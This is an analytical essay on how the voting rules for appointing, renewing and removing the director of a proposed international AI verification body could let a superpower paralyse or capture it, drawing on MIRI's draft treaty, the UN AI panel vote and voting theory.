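# Voting rules for appointing and removing the head of an international AI verification body

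## The post, the voting rules and the two dangers

An international AI verification body is a proposed organisation of states that would check whether AI developers keep to the limits of a treaty. The obvious models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants. The member states of each choose one official to run its staff. An AI verification body would need a similar director, and its founding treaty would have to set out how states elect the director, whether the director may serve a second term, and who can end the appointment early.

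Such clauses matter here because the United States and China are far ahead of other states in AI. If they did not take part, an inspectorate would have little of importance to inspect, and either of them might prefer a director who does not scrutinize it closely. This raises two questions about any voting rule. Could one AI superpower stop the body from having a working director at all? Could it put its own person in the post?

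### What the director would decide

Each member state would first declare in writing the large data centres on its territory, the number of advanced chips in them, and the biggest training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) carried out there. Inspectors would compare the declarations with chip sales, electricity use and satellite images, then visit some of the sites to count hardware and read logs. If an operator could not explain a mismatch, the body would report a breach to the member states, which would decide on the consequences.

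Staff would do nearly all of this, but the director would still make a few choices, and they are the ones states care about. Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so the director has to settle which sites they visit and how often. A visit can expose trade secrets, military contracts and the true size of a country's chip stock. The director also decides how to report what inspectors find. If they count 11,000 chips where the state declared 10,000, that may be a clerical error or a sign of a hidden training run, and the director has to choose between the words "discrepancy" and "breach". Hiring matters too, because many of the people able to audit a leading AI company have worked at one, so a good share of the plausible inspectors are American or Chinese. Whoever picks the heads of division also decides who sees the raw findings.

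The director's powers would be limited. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an illustrative text for a ban on superintelligence, an executive council (a small group of member states that supervises the body between full meetings) approves surprise inspections, though the director can change the treaty's computing limits immediately, for thirty days, if delay would be a security risk. But the director's judgement would probably count for more in AI than in older fields of arms control, because the evidence would be more ambiguous and a verdict would depend more on who makes it. War on the Rocks (2026), in an analysis of the talks between Washington and Beijing, pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology with both civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect and states unwilling to disclose what they have.

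Smaller states would have their own reasons to fight over the post. The United States and China can use their satellites and large intelligence services to monitor each other to some extent without an inspectorate. Most other members can't, so they would rely on the director's report for nearly everything they know about compliance. If the director slanted that report, these members would be worse off than if they had no report and knew they were uninformed.

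### Four voting rules in a body of ten states

A hypothetical body has ten member states. A and B are AI superpowers, and the other eight are small in AI terms. Under the rules that give states unequal votes, the treaty distributes 100 votes by computing power: 35 to A, 25 to B and 5 to each of the other eight.

Under *consensus*, a candidate becomes director if no member formally objects, and nobody has to vote in favour. Each of the ten states therefore effectively has a veto over the choice.

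Under a *two-thirds supermajority* rule, each state has one vote and a candidate needs seven of the ten, since two-thirds of ten is 6.67. The blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a candidate, is therefore four states. A and B would need two partners to block a candidate, while the eight small states can elect a director whom both superpowers oppose. The threshold is always seven if the treaty requires two-thirds of all members. If it requires two-thirds of members *present and voting*, abstentions and absences are not counted. If three states abstain, for example, seven votes remain, so five are enough to elect a director and three are enough to block one.

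*Weighted voting* gives members different numbers of votes, in this case based on their computing power. If an appointment needs more than half of the 100 votes, A and B can appoint whomever they like with their combined 60, and the other eight states cannot stop them with their 40. Neither superpower can block a candidate alone. If the threshold is two-thirds, a candidate needs 67 votes, but the nine states other than A hold only 65. A's share of more than one-third therefore gives it a veto, even though no clause of the treaty does. B still cannot block a candidate alone.

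A *double majority* requires a decision to pass two counts, for example a majority of states (six) and a majority of weighted votes (51). Neither camp can appoint a director without help from the other, because the eight small states have too few weighted votes and the superpowers are only two states. A and B can still block a decision together, as can any five states.

| Rule | Needed to appoint | Can one superpower block alone? | Can A and B impose a director on the other eight? | Can the eight impose one on A and B? | Small states A needs to win against B |
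|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | Yes, like every state | No | No | Impossible |
| Two-thirds of all members | 7 states | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| Weighted, simple majority | 51 votes | No | Yes | No | 4 |
| Weighted, two-thirds | 67 votes | A can, B cannot | No | No | 7 |
| Double majority | 6 states and 51 votes | No | No | No | 5 |

The last column covers a contest in which each superpower backs its own candidate. Simple weighted voting is the easiest rule for A, which needs only four of the eight small states. B would need six under the same rule, and under weighted two-thirds voting it could not beat A even with all eight. These results depend on the invented weights. If A and B had 30 votes each, neither could block a two-thirds vote alone. If a treaty recalculated the weights every few years, a state could gain or lose a veto without any change to the voting rule.

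### Paralysis and capture

Paralysis means that the body has no director, or only a weak acting one, because a state is blocking the appointment. Routine inspections may well continue, but nobody has the standing to send inspectors somewhere contentious or to sign a finding against a powerful member.

Capture means that a director is in post but serves one state's interests, because that state controls appointment, renewal or removal. It need not involve bribery or even an instruction. A director who knows that one capital will decide on a second term can put off an awkward visit and choose softer words, and from outside the body will look as if it is working. An empty chair is at least visible. (States can also gain influence through money, seconded staff or intelligence that they choose to share, and no voting rule does much about that.)

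Protection against one danger tends to weaken protection against the other. In a body of *n* states with one vote each, if *q* votes are enough to appoint, then *n* − *q* + 1 votes are enough to block. With ten states, a simple majority means six to appoint and five to block, two-thirds means seven and four, and unanimity means ten and one. Each additional vote a would-be captor needs is one fewer that a would-be blocker needs. Weighting the votes changes which states can form these groups but doesn't remove the trade-off. A double majority makes capture harder because the captor has to win both counts, but it also makes blocking easier because the blocker has to prevent a majority in only one.

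The outcomes are likely to be less clear-cut in practice than in the arithmetic, because one danger can lead to the other. A state with a veto can reject every candidate, wait months while an acting director serves, and then agree to a candidate it prefers. The others may accept just to fill the post. The state would then have used the consensus rule to get a director it could not have imposed in a single vote. The reverse can happen too. Under the two-thirds rule, the eight small states can elect a director against the wishes of both superpowers. But the superpowers own the data centres that matter and could refuse to let inspectors in, so the body would be able to inspect very little.

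### Two steps to appoint, and three occasions to vote

International organisations often choose a head in two steps. An executive council proposes a candidate, and the assembly of all member states, which normally have one vote each, makes the appointment. The OPCW follows this pattern. At the IAEA, the board appoints and the general conference approves, which has much the same effect. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, the council alone appoints the head.

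The first step can change who is able to block a candidate. Suppose the ten states elect a council of five, made up of A, B and three others, and the council also decides by two-thirds. Proposing a candidate then takes four votes, so A and B can together block anyone, whereas in the assembly they would need two more states. If the council works by consensus, either superpower can block a candidate alone. The assembly can usually refuse the council's candidate but cannot propose its own. A treaty could therefore provide for an open election by all members while leaving the real decision to a few of them, so the rule for allocating council seats may matter as much as the voting threshold.

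States vote on the post when they appoint someone, renew a term or remove the incumbent. In an appointment, they can only guess how each candidate would behave in office. In a renewal, they judge an incumbent with a record, and if that record includes a finding against a powerful state, that state has a motive to refuse a second term. It can do so without a charge or evidence if it has enough votes or a veto. A removal cuts a term short, and somebody normally has to propose it and defend it in the open. A failed appointment vote leaves the post empty, while a failed removal vote leaves the incumbent in office.

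### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about inspection. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but they could not agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both texts otherwise described nearly the same thing, an exchange of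 views on risks and benefits.

War on the Rocks noted that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of verification or enforcement. It classed both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Such measures can be useful in a crisis, but they are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing the military information it owed under the Vienna Document, a European agreement of this type.

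In November the United States and China made more promises about AI but appointed no inspectors. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, before leaving for China, spoke of sharing testing methods and of a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In the Chinese state agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of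 keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to a single report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the session took place as planned or what resulted. Three days before that date, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties would be the first thing in this process that an inspector could check. A treaty body would still be a long way off, and Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported.

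### What kinds of evidence there are

No AI inspectorate exists, so all the evidence on how its director would fare is indirect. Draft treaties contain voting clauses, but no state has negotiated them or been bound by them. Theory and arithmetic can establish what a rule permits, as in the ten-state example. For larger bodies, the usual tool is a voting power index, which measures how often a member's vote would change the result across all possible combinations of votes. Real states, however, vote in blocs and trade favours, and some depend on a superpower for chips, so their votes are not random.

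Election records show what states did when a real post was at stake, but they come from organisations that deal with nuclear material, chemicals, trade or money, where the stakes for the great powers were different. They also leave out candidates who never stood because a powerful government had let its objection be known, so a long run of unanimous appointments may result from a veto that nobody had to use. Dismissals are rarer, and the circumstances of each are different. Court rulings can show what legal protection a dismissed official has, but only in organisations that accept a court's authority. Researchers can also recount the votes from a past election under another rule, but this assumes that states would have voted the same way, and governments that knew the threshold was different would probably have put up different candidates.

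## Rules in draft AI treaties and in the first AI bodies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Its *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an International Superintelligence Agency, and *Article III* sets unusually specific rules for choosing and dismissing the agency's head. MIRI's authors write that they are not policymakers. Their text is good evidence of what people worried about superintelligence would want and of the questions a drafter can easily miss, but not of how governments would behave when filling a real post.

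### The council in the MIRI draft

An executive council of 15 states would appoint the director by a two-thirds majority for four years, renewable once, and could recall the director at any time by the same majority. Article III lists no grounds for a recall. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). The conference of all parties would elect the other ten members for two years, half of them each year. Each member would have one vote, and the permanent members would have no veto. The council would need only a simple majority to approve a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site.

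MIRI justifies the five permanent seats by analogy with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The five original nuclear-weapon states were also the five permanent members of the Security Council, and the treaty would probably have failed without them. The analogy fits AI only loosely. The United States and China would get seats under any sensible formula, but Britain, France and Russia would get theirs because of the settlement reached in 1945. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would have no seat. MIRI suggests that Taiwan accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

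If two-thirds means two-thirds of the whole 15-member council, a candidate needs ten votes and six members can block. The United States and China would each need five partners to block. If Britain and France joined it, the United States would still need three elected members, while China and Russia together would need four. All five permanent members together would be one vote short of blocking, so the ten elected members, if they all agreed, could appoint or recall a director against their wishes.

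Much therefore depends on who holds the ten elected seats. The draft calls for "equitable geographic representation" and leaves the details to an Annex A, but MIRI has not fully written its annexes. One more seat for a region with many American allies, or for one where China is the main lender, could decide whether a superpower gets the six votes it needs. That annex would probably matter more to negotiators from either country than the two-thirds clause.

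### Two-thirds of the council, or of those voting

Article III does not specify whether the two-thirds majority is of all 15 members or of members present and voting. The quorum, the number that must attend for a vote to be valid, is two-thirds of the council, or ten. If only members who vote count, the threshold falls as attendance falls:

| Members voting | Votes needed to appoint or recall | Votes needed to block |
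|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 6 |
| 14 | 10 | 5 |
| 13 | 9 | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 11 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 |

Seven states could thus recall a director without the support of the other eight. Absences can decide the outcome even when attendance is well above ten. If nine members want the director out, six do not, and all 15 vote, the recall fails because it needs ten votes. If two of the six miss the meeting or abstain, only 13 members vote, and nine votes are enough to pass the recall. A superpower that wants the recall would then have to persuade two governments to stay away or abstain, which is probably easier than persuading one to vote against a director it supports.

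The six defenders have one sure defence. If they all stay away, the nine remaining members are too few for a quorum and the council cannot vote. But this works only if all six take part, and a partial boycott is worse for the director than none. The threshold could even fall below seven votes if members who attend but abstain count towards the quorum, as they normally would. With ten members present and four abstaining, four of the six votes cast would be enough.

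A lawyer could argue for counting two-thirds of all Executive Council members or only of those present and voting. The phrase "present and voting" appears in Article III only in a paragraph about approving technical changes, so its absence from the clause on the director could be deliberate. But MIRI's commentary describes the voting procedures as following the IAEA's Statute, and a lawyer could look there for the missing definition. Writing "two-thirds of the members of the Executive Council" would settle the matter, but every abstention or absence would then help whoever wants to block an appointment or a recall.

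That paragraph on technical changes raises a second difficulty because it calls for the council to decide "matters of substance" by consensus as far as possible and, if it has found none after 24 hours, to vote by simple majority. Choosing a director is surely a matter of substance. The specific two-thirds clause would presumably override the simple majority, but the council might still have to seek consensus first. The director is supposed to help with that, which would be awkward if the council were discussing the director's own recall. Still, a single objecting state could hold up a decision for only one day.

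### A second term and an empty post

Article III allows a second term but does not specify how the council grants it. If a renewal counts as an appointment, the director needs ten of the 15 votes, so six states can block it. If it counts as one of the "other decisions" for which a majority is enough, the director needs eight votes, and it takes eight states to block the renewal.

Under the first interpretation, a dissatisfied superpower could remove the director more easily by waiting until the fourth year and refusing a second term than by recall. Refusal would take six votes, its own and those of five partners, while recall would take ten. By the fourth year, every elected seat would have come up for election at least once since the appointment. The director couldn't know which elected states would be voting on the renewal, but would know that the United States and China would be.

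Article III does not provide for a deputy, an acting director or a deadline for filling the post, and it does not keep an outgoing director in office until the council agrees on a successor. If six states blocked every candidate, the agency would have staff but no director. The council could still approve a challenge inspection by majority, but nobody could use the powers that the draft gives to the director alone.

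### The director's power over technical limits

The most important of these is the emergency power to change the treaty's limits for thirty days. It covers the size of training runs, the size of the chip clusters that states must declare and the boundaries of restricted research. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps done in training an AI model. States would have to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility.

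MIRI presumably had in mind a director who tightens these limits after a surprising technical advance, but the clause would also permit loosening them. A director loyal to one superpower could raise the training limit on the ground that some defensive research could not wait. By MIRI's estimate, 16 H100s need about a week for a run of 10^22 operations. At that rate, roughly 4,000 of them could complete a run of 10^25 operations, ten times the limit, in under thirty days. A large AI company has far more chips than that. The council could let the change lapse after the thirty days, but the model would already have been trained.

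A director could also do the opposite and tighten a limit against a superpower's wishes. The change expires after thirty days unless a majority of council members present and voting approves it, which means eight votes if all 15 vote. A superpower that can gather eight votes against the change can therefore let it expire. A determined director might then try to issue the same change again, and Article III has no rule on whether that is allowed.

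The director also has a say in exemptions. Under Article IV of the draft, the council can permit larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology or safety testing by a two-thirds vote, but only if the director deems them safe. Formally, the director could therefore refuse an exemption that all 15 states want. But the ten states needed to pass an exemption are also enough to recall the director and appoint a more accommodating one, so a refusal holds only as long as some of those states find a dismissal too embarrassing.

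MIRI acknowledges in its commentary that some governments might not trust the agency to be independent of its most powerful members. It mentions starting with the United States and China alone as one alternative. The voting rule would then hardly matter, because in a body of two members a simple majority, a two-thirds majority and consensus all require both votes. Either country could block any candidate and leave the post of director empty. MIRI also points to nuclear arms treaties such as START, under which each side checked the other's compliance. A treaty of that type needs no director, but smaller states would have no inspector of their own to rely on.

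### Drafts without a rule for the director

Other drafts leave the voting rules for later. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a similar ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Under Article VI, states would promise to negotiate "in good faith" over an agency to verify compliance, but the draft gives that agency no director, council or voting rule. Its head would matter a great deal, because the agency could adjust the cap, and even lift it if it obtained compelling evidence that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built safely.

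Postponing the agency makes the treaty easier to sign, but it also affects later bargaining. The cap would already bind states when they began negotiating over the agency. Until they agreed, verification would rely largely on governments' reports about their own hardware, because the draft also leaves access for independent evaluators to later talks. A superpower content with self-reporting could keep rejecting proposed voting rules. It would not need a formal veto over the director, because the agency could hardly work without its signature.

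*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general treaty followed by more specific protocols. It recommends leaving most new institutions to the protocols so that states can agree on the main treaty quickly. The protocol on AI safety would set up a political council, a scientific commission, an agency for standards and monitoring, a joint laboratory and a body to settle disputes. The paper calls for a "legitimate and globally representative process" for decisions about global risks, but it does not propose a voting rule for the council or a procedure for choosing the agency's head.

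Their division of labour would nevertheless make the head of the agency less powerful than MIRI's director. The agency would monitor compliance and recommend enforcement, while the council would set the risk thresholds and apply sanctions. A captured agency head could still soften a report but could not change a threshold alone. However, states would have a second post to fight over, the head of the joint laboratory. The laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to train AI systems above a certain level of risk, so a superpower might value an ally there more than one at the head of the agency.

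Only MIRI's draft sets a voting threshold for the director, and it gives every council member an equal vote. None of the three drafts uses weighted votes or a double majority for the post, which would do the most to account for the gap between the superpowers and other countries.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

States have meanwhile begun to create AI bodies, though none of them carries out inspections. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The founding members included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*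 (2026) records that eight more states signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the original 29, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

The official summaries of the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization do not cover how it will choose its head. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) both give the organization's purposes, legal status and seat in Shanghai, but neither mentions a head, a council or a voting rule. The agreement itself may well contain all of these. The Russian foreign ministry has published it, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*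 (2026) on the Russian business site Klerk.ru.

In November, after the signing, China became the first of the then 38 founding members to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it the same month. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the effective date of both the Russian decree and the agreement, but it may have confused the two. Delegates have held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

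WAICO would be a weak test of either danger even if its voting rule were known. Klerk.ru describes its tasks as sharing experience and technology, coordinating national strategies and running joint research and teaching projects, so its head would have no findings to suppress. The United States is not a member, so the election of the first head can't become a contest between the two superpowers. If the organization required a two-thirds vote of all 38 members, China would need 25 other states to elect its candidate, but no rival of comparable weight would be recruiting the 13 states needed to block. China also proposed the organization, hosts it and, as depositary of its agreement, formally receives other states' acceptances. Its influence would probably depend more on these roles than on its single vote.

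### The UN scientific panel on AI

The United Nations has held a recorded vote on appointments to an AI body, with one superpower opposed. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The panel's task is to write an annual report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and effects. A negotiating draft of its mandate, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited its work to non-military AI.

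The UN Secretary-General proposed 40 experts for a three-year term on the AI panel, and the General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The American delegate had requested the recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted that a vote was held. The objection was specific to this panel, since at the same meeting the Assembly appointed an American and a Mexican to the Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that oversees the UN system, without a vote.

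The result depended heavily on the Assembly's voting rule. The list won 98 per cent of the votes cast for or against, with only two states opposed, but 72 of the UN's 193 members did not take part. If the rule had required two-thirds of all members, the list would have needed 129 votes and fallen 12 short. Under consensus, the American objection alone would have blocked it. Some of the absent states would surely have taken part if their votes had been needed.

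The United States lost the vote, and the panel went ahead without its consent, as a majority rule allows. But the experts can work from published research without entering an American data centre, so the United States could tolerate being outvoted in a way that it could not if the Assembly were choosing an inspector. Its opposition to even this panel suggests it would fight much harder over who heads an inspectorate.

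Ukraine abstained because of one expert, nominated by Russia. Its delegate had "serious reservations" about the expert, citing links to Russian institutions and the management of a large state-owned bank. Ukraine supported the panel, but the Assembly voted on all 40 names as one list, so Ukraine could not oppose this expert without opposing the other 39. Voting on a list makes it harder to block one person. An election for a single director would lack that protection unless states filled the post together with others, for example by agreeing on the director, the deputies and the heads of division in one vote. A superpower might accept a director it disliked in exchange for a deputy it trusted, though it would also have someone inside the director's office.

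## Theory: what a voting threshold does to appointment and to removal

If the ten-state body elects and dismisses its director by two-thirds of all members, either decision needs seven votes, so six are not enough. A failed election leaves the post empty, but after a failed dismissal the body still has a director.

A high threshold for appointments helps any state that wants the body weak. A superpower needs only three partners to keep the post empty, and the four states don't have to agree on an alternative candidate or on their reasons for objecting. A high threshold for removals makes the director more independent, because a superpower angered by a finding has to recruit six partners to dismiss the director who signed it.

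### One threshold or two

MIRI's draft treaty requires a two-thirds vote both to appoint and to remove the director. One good argument for using the same threshold is that any group large enough to dismiss a director is also large enough to elect a successor. If appointing took seven votes and dismissing only six, six states could empty a post they could not fill. Germany's constitution prevents this for the chancellor, whom parliament can dismiss only by electing someone else. This argument counts against a removal threshold lower than the appointment threshold, but not against a higher one.

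| Votes to appoint | Votes to remove | States that can keep the post empty | States that can save an incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The nearest thing to an official standard concerns ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against governments. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommends in its *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019) that removing an ombudsman require at least as large a majority as electing one, and preferably a larger one. It also recommends that parliament be able to remove an ombudsman only on grounds listed in law, such as incapacity or misconduct. In an earlier opinion on a national human rights protector, the Venice Commission (2011) objected to a constitution that allowed dismissal by a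 simple majority.

Removal can require fewer votes than appointment even when the fraction is the same. GANHRI, the global alliance of national human rights institutions, criticised a law that required the votes of two-thirds of all members of parliament to elect an ombudsman but only two-thirds of those present to dismiss one.

The standard for ombudsmen has a drawback when applied to an inspectorate. The main risk to an ombudsman is dismissal by the government under investigation. An inspectorate's director might instead be working for a powerful member, and a high removal threshold protects a captured director as well as an honest one. With six votes to appoint and eight to remove, a superpower needs five partners to install its own person but only two to keep that person in office. The combination of thresholds that protects best against paralysis and dismissal therefore also helps a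 member that controls the director.

A treaty can also change what happens when a vote fails. If the outgoing director stays until states elect a successor, no state can leave the post vacant by blocking candidates, but under a two-thirds rule four states that like the incumbent can prolong the term indefinitely. If a deputy takes over, a superpower that prefers the deputy to every likely candidate has a reason to block them all. The treaty might instead lower the threshold from seven votes to six after three months of failed ballots. Six states that agreed on a candidate would then know they only had to wait, though the delay would give the two camps time to find a compromise.

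### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

In 1962 the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to choose a threshold in "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", a chapter available on Econlib. They imagined one person deciding how many members of a group should have to agree before it can act. This person weighs two drawbacks. The first is the harm from decisions that others take against the person's wishes, which shrinks as the required number rises and reaches zero under unanimity. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises slowly at first because the group can do without any member who asks too much. It rises steeply close to unanimity because the others then need every member's consent, so each member can hold out for large concessions. The best rule minimizes the two drawbacks combined.

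When states appoint a director, one that is outvoted spends years under someone it distrusts, but reaching agreement takes months of bargaining while the post stays empty. Some invented numbers show how the sum of these two harms changes with the voting rule in the ten-state body. If the rule allows an appointment without the consent of k members, being outvoted counts as 2k points of harm to a state, and bargaining counts as 20/(k + 1) points.

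| States that must agree | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if agreement costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 17.3 |
| 9 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A typical state would choose a threshold of eight. A small state that relies on the inspectorate for its information might find an empty post twice as harmful, and would choose six or seven. A superpower that would be content with fewer inspections loses nothing from delay and cares only about being outvoted, so it would choose ten. Buchanan and Tullock reached the same result in their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, where they conclude that anyone who loses nothing in the process of reaching agreement should want unanimous consent.

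A state that is outvoted on a removal loses a director it trusts. If states can't agree on a removal, a director who may be biased or incompetent stays in office, but inspections continue. For most states that is probably less harmful than an empty post, so the same reasoning supports a higher threshold for removal than for appointment. Buchanan and Tullock argued that a group should not make all its decisions under one rule, and that members should insist on wider agreement where a decision could hurt them badly.

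They also argued that lower thresholds can be acceptable if a group can act only through general rules that treat everyone alike, because each member then has less to fear from being outvoted. A treaty could set the number of inspections by formula, say one visit a year for every 10,000 declared chips, which would leave the director less freedom to single out a country. A superpower might then tolerate a director it had voted against.

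The theory depends on people choosing the rule before they know which side of later votes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock warned that it has little relevance where members can foresee lasting coalitions and one of these is already stronger. AI comes close to this case, since the United States and China know that inspectors would spend most of their time at American and Chinese sites. The theory is therefore a better guide to what each state would demand than to what they would all agree on.

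### How far to protect a director from the members

Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi (2004), in *Endogenous Political Institutions*, start from the point at which a leader is already in office and ask how many voters it should take to block what the leader does. The larger the share, the more "insulated" the leader. A good leader proposes reforms that benefit most people but not all, while a bad one takes the public's wealth. If blocking is easy, a minority can stop good reforms. If it is hard, a bad leader can rob more people. In the 2002 working-paper version, the best share in the simplest case is

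*M* = 1/2 − (2*Ab* / *l*²*γ*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

where *p* is the probability that the leader is good, *b* is how much a bad leader can take, *γ* is the value of a reform, *l* is how widely voters differ in what they gain from it, and *A* is how far opinion might shift after the leader takes office. If the first bracket equals 0.6, the best share is 43 per cent when nine leaders in ten are good, 30 per cent when three in four are, and 10 per cent when six in ten are. When only half are good, it falls to zero and any opposition at all can block.

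For an inspectorate, the "reform" is a contested visit or finding, and the bad leader is a director who passes a country's trade secrets to its rival or overlooks a friend's breach. States should make the director harder to overrule if they value inspections highly and trust the way they chose the director, and easier to overrule if a bad director could do them great damage. Aghion and colleagues take *p* as given, but the appointment rule would surely affect it, because a director who needed votes from both camps is less likely to favour one of them. A high threshold for appointment can therefore justify a high threshold for removal, though it also leaves the post vacant more often.

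The formula never gives a share above one half. Under MIRI's draft, eight of the 15 council members (53 per cent, close to that maximum) can let the director's emergency change to the treaty's limits lapse. Recalling the director takes ten members (67 per cent), and the model does not support a figure that high. But the model deals with blocking a single act, whereas the fear of dismissal can influence every finding a director makes, which is a reason to protect the director more strongly than any one decision.

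The model may also help explain a negotiator's position. Aghion and colleagues concluded that designers who know they will control appointments would want their leader to be as hard to block as possible. A superpower that expected to choose the director would therefore favour a high removal threshold, while one that expected to lose the election would want an easy recall. In national data, they found that ethnically divided countries tend to have less constrained leaders, which they interpreted as dominant groups protecting their own rulers. The link weakens in some of their tests once they account for income, and countries are a distant comparison for an inspectorate.

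### A second term as a removal vote

If a director can serve a second term, states get another vote on whether to keep that person. The director leaves if the renewal vote fails, but would stay in office if a removal vote failed. Refusing a second term therefore takes fewer votes than dismissal, as under MIRI's draft. In the ten-state body, a hostile superpower needs three partners to block renewal, instead of the six it needs for dismissal. The United States needed only its own veto to deny UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term in 1996.

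In its 2011 opinion, the Venice Commission warned of a "great risk" that hopes of re-election would influence an official's work. Its later principles for ombudsmen recommend a single term of at least seven years. A seven-year single term would also give a blocking minority fewer votes to block than a four-year renewable one, because states would vote on the post four times in 28 years instead of seven.

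A single seven-year term would make the director less accountable. Members would lose their only routine chance to replace one who is timid, slow or out of touch with the technology but has not committed misconduct, and seven years is a long time in AI. Each appointment would also matter more, so states would probably fight harder over it and leave the post empty for longer. A director who cannot be re-elected may also still want a job afterwards, perhaps with a government or company under inspection.

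A treaty could keep the scheduled review but reverse its default, so that the director continues into a second term unless two-thirds of members vote against it. A superpower would then need six partners to block the second term, as it would for a dismissal. This seems a reasonable compromise if states are unwilling to give up the review, although the director would still have a scheduled vote to worry about. If states mainly fear pressure from a superpower, a single term is safer.

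### Would a superpower join without a veto?

Both models ignore a superpower's ability to stay out of the body or leave it, which is the best argument for giving it a veto over the director. Suppose that a superpower values inspections of its rival at 10 points, that a hostile director would do it 40 points of harm through lost secrets and unfair accusations, and that it sees a 30 per cent chance of getting one. Membership is then worth 10 − (0.3 × 40) = −2 points, so it stays out. A veto would eliminate the risk of a hostile director, but the rival would demand a veto too. If the two vetoes left the post empty half the time, and inspections were useful only when the post was filled, membership would be worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points and the superpower would join.

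The obvious objection is that the veto secures the superpower's membership in a body that cannot act. If the post were empty nine-tenths of the time, membership would still be worth 1, so the superpower would join even though the inspectorate would carry out very few inspections.

Recent American withdrawals are a partial test of the participation argument. In January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. His memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), cites American interests as the reason and does not mention voting rules. The list includes the UN climate convention, whose members decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule. The United States chose to leave even though it could block decisions there. The list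 does not include the IAEA or the OPCW, where other states can outvote the United States on the choice of a head.

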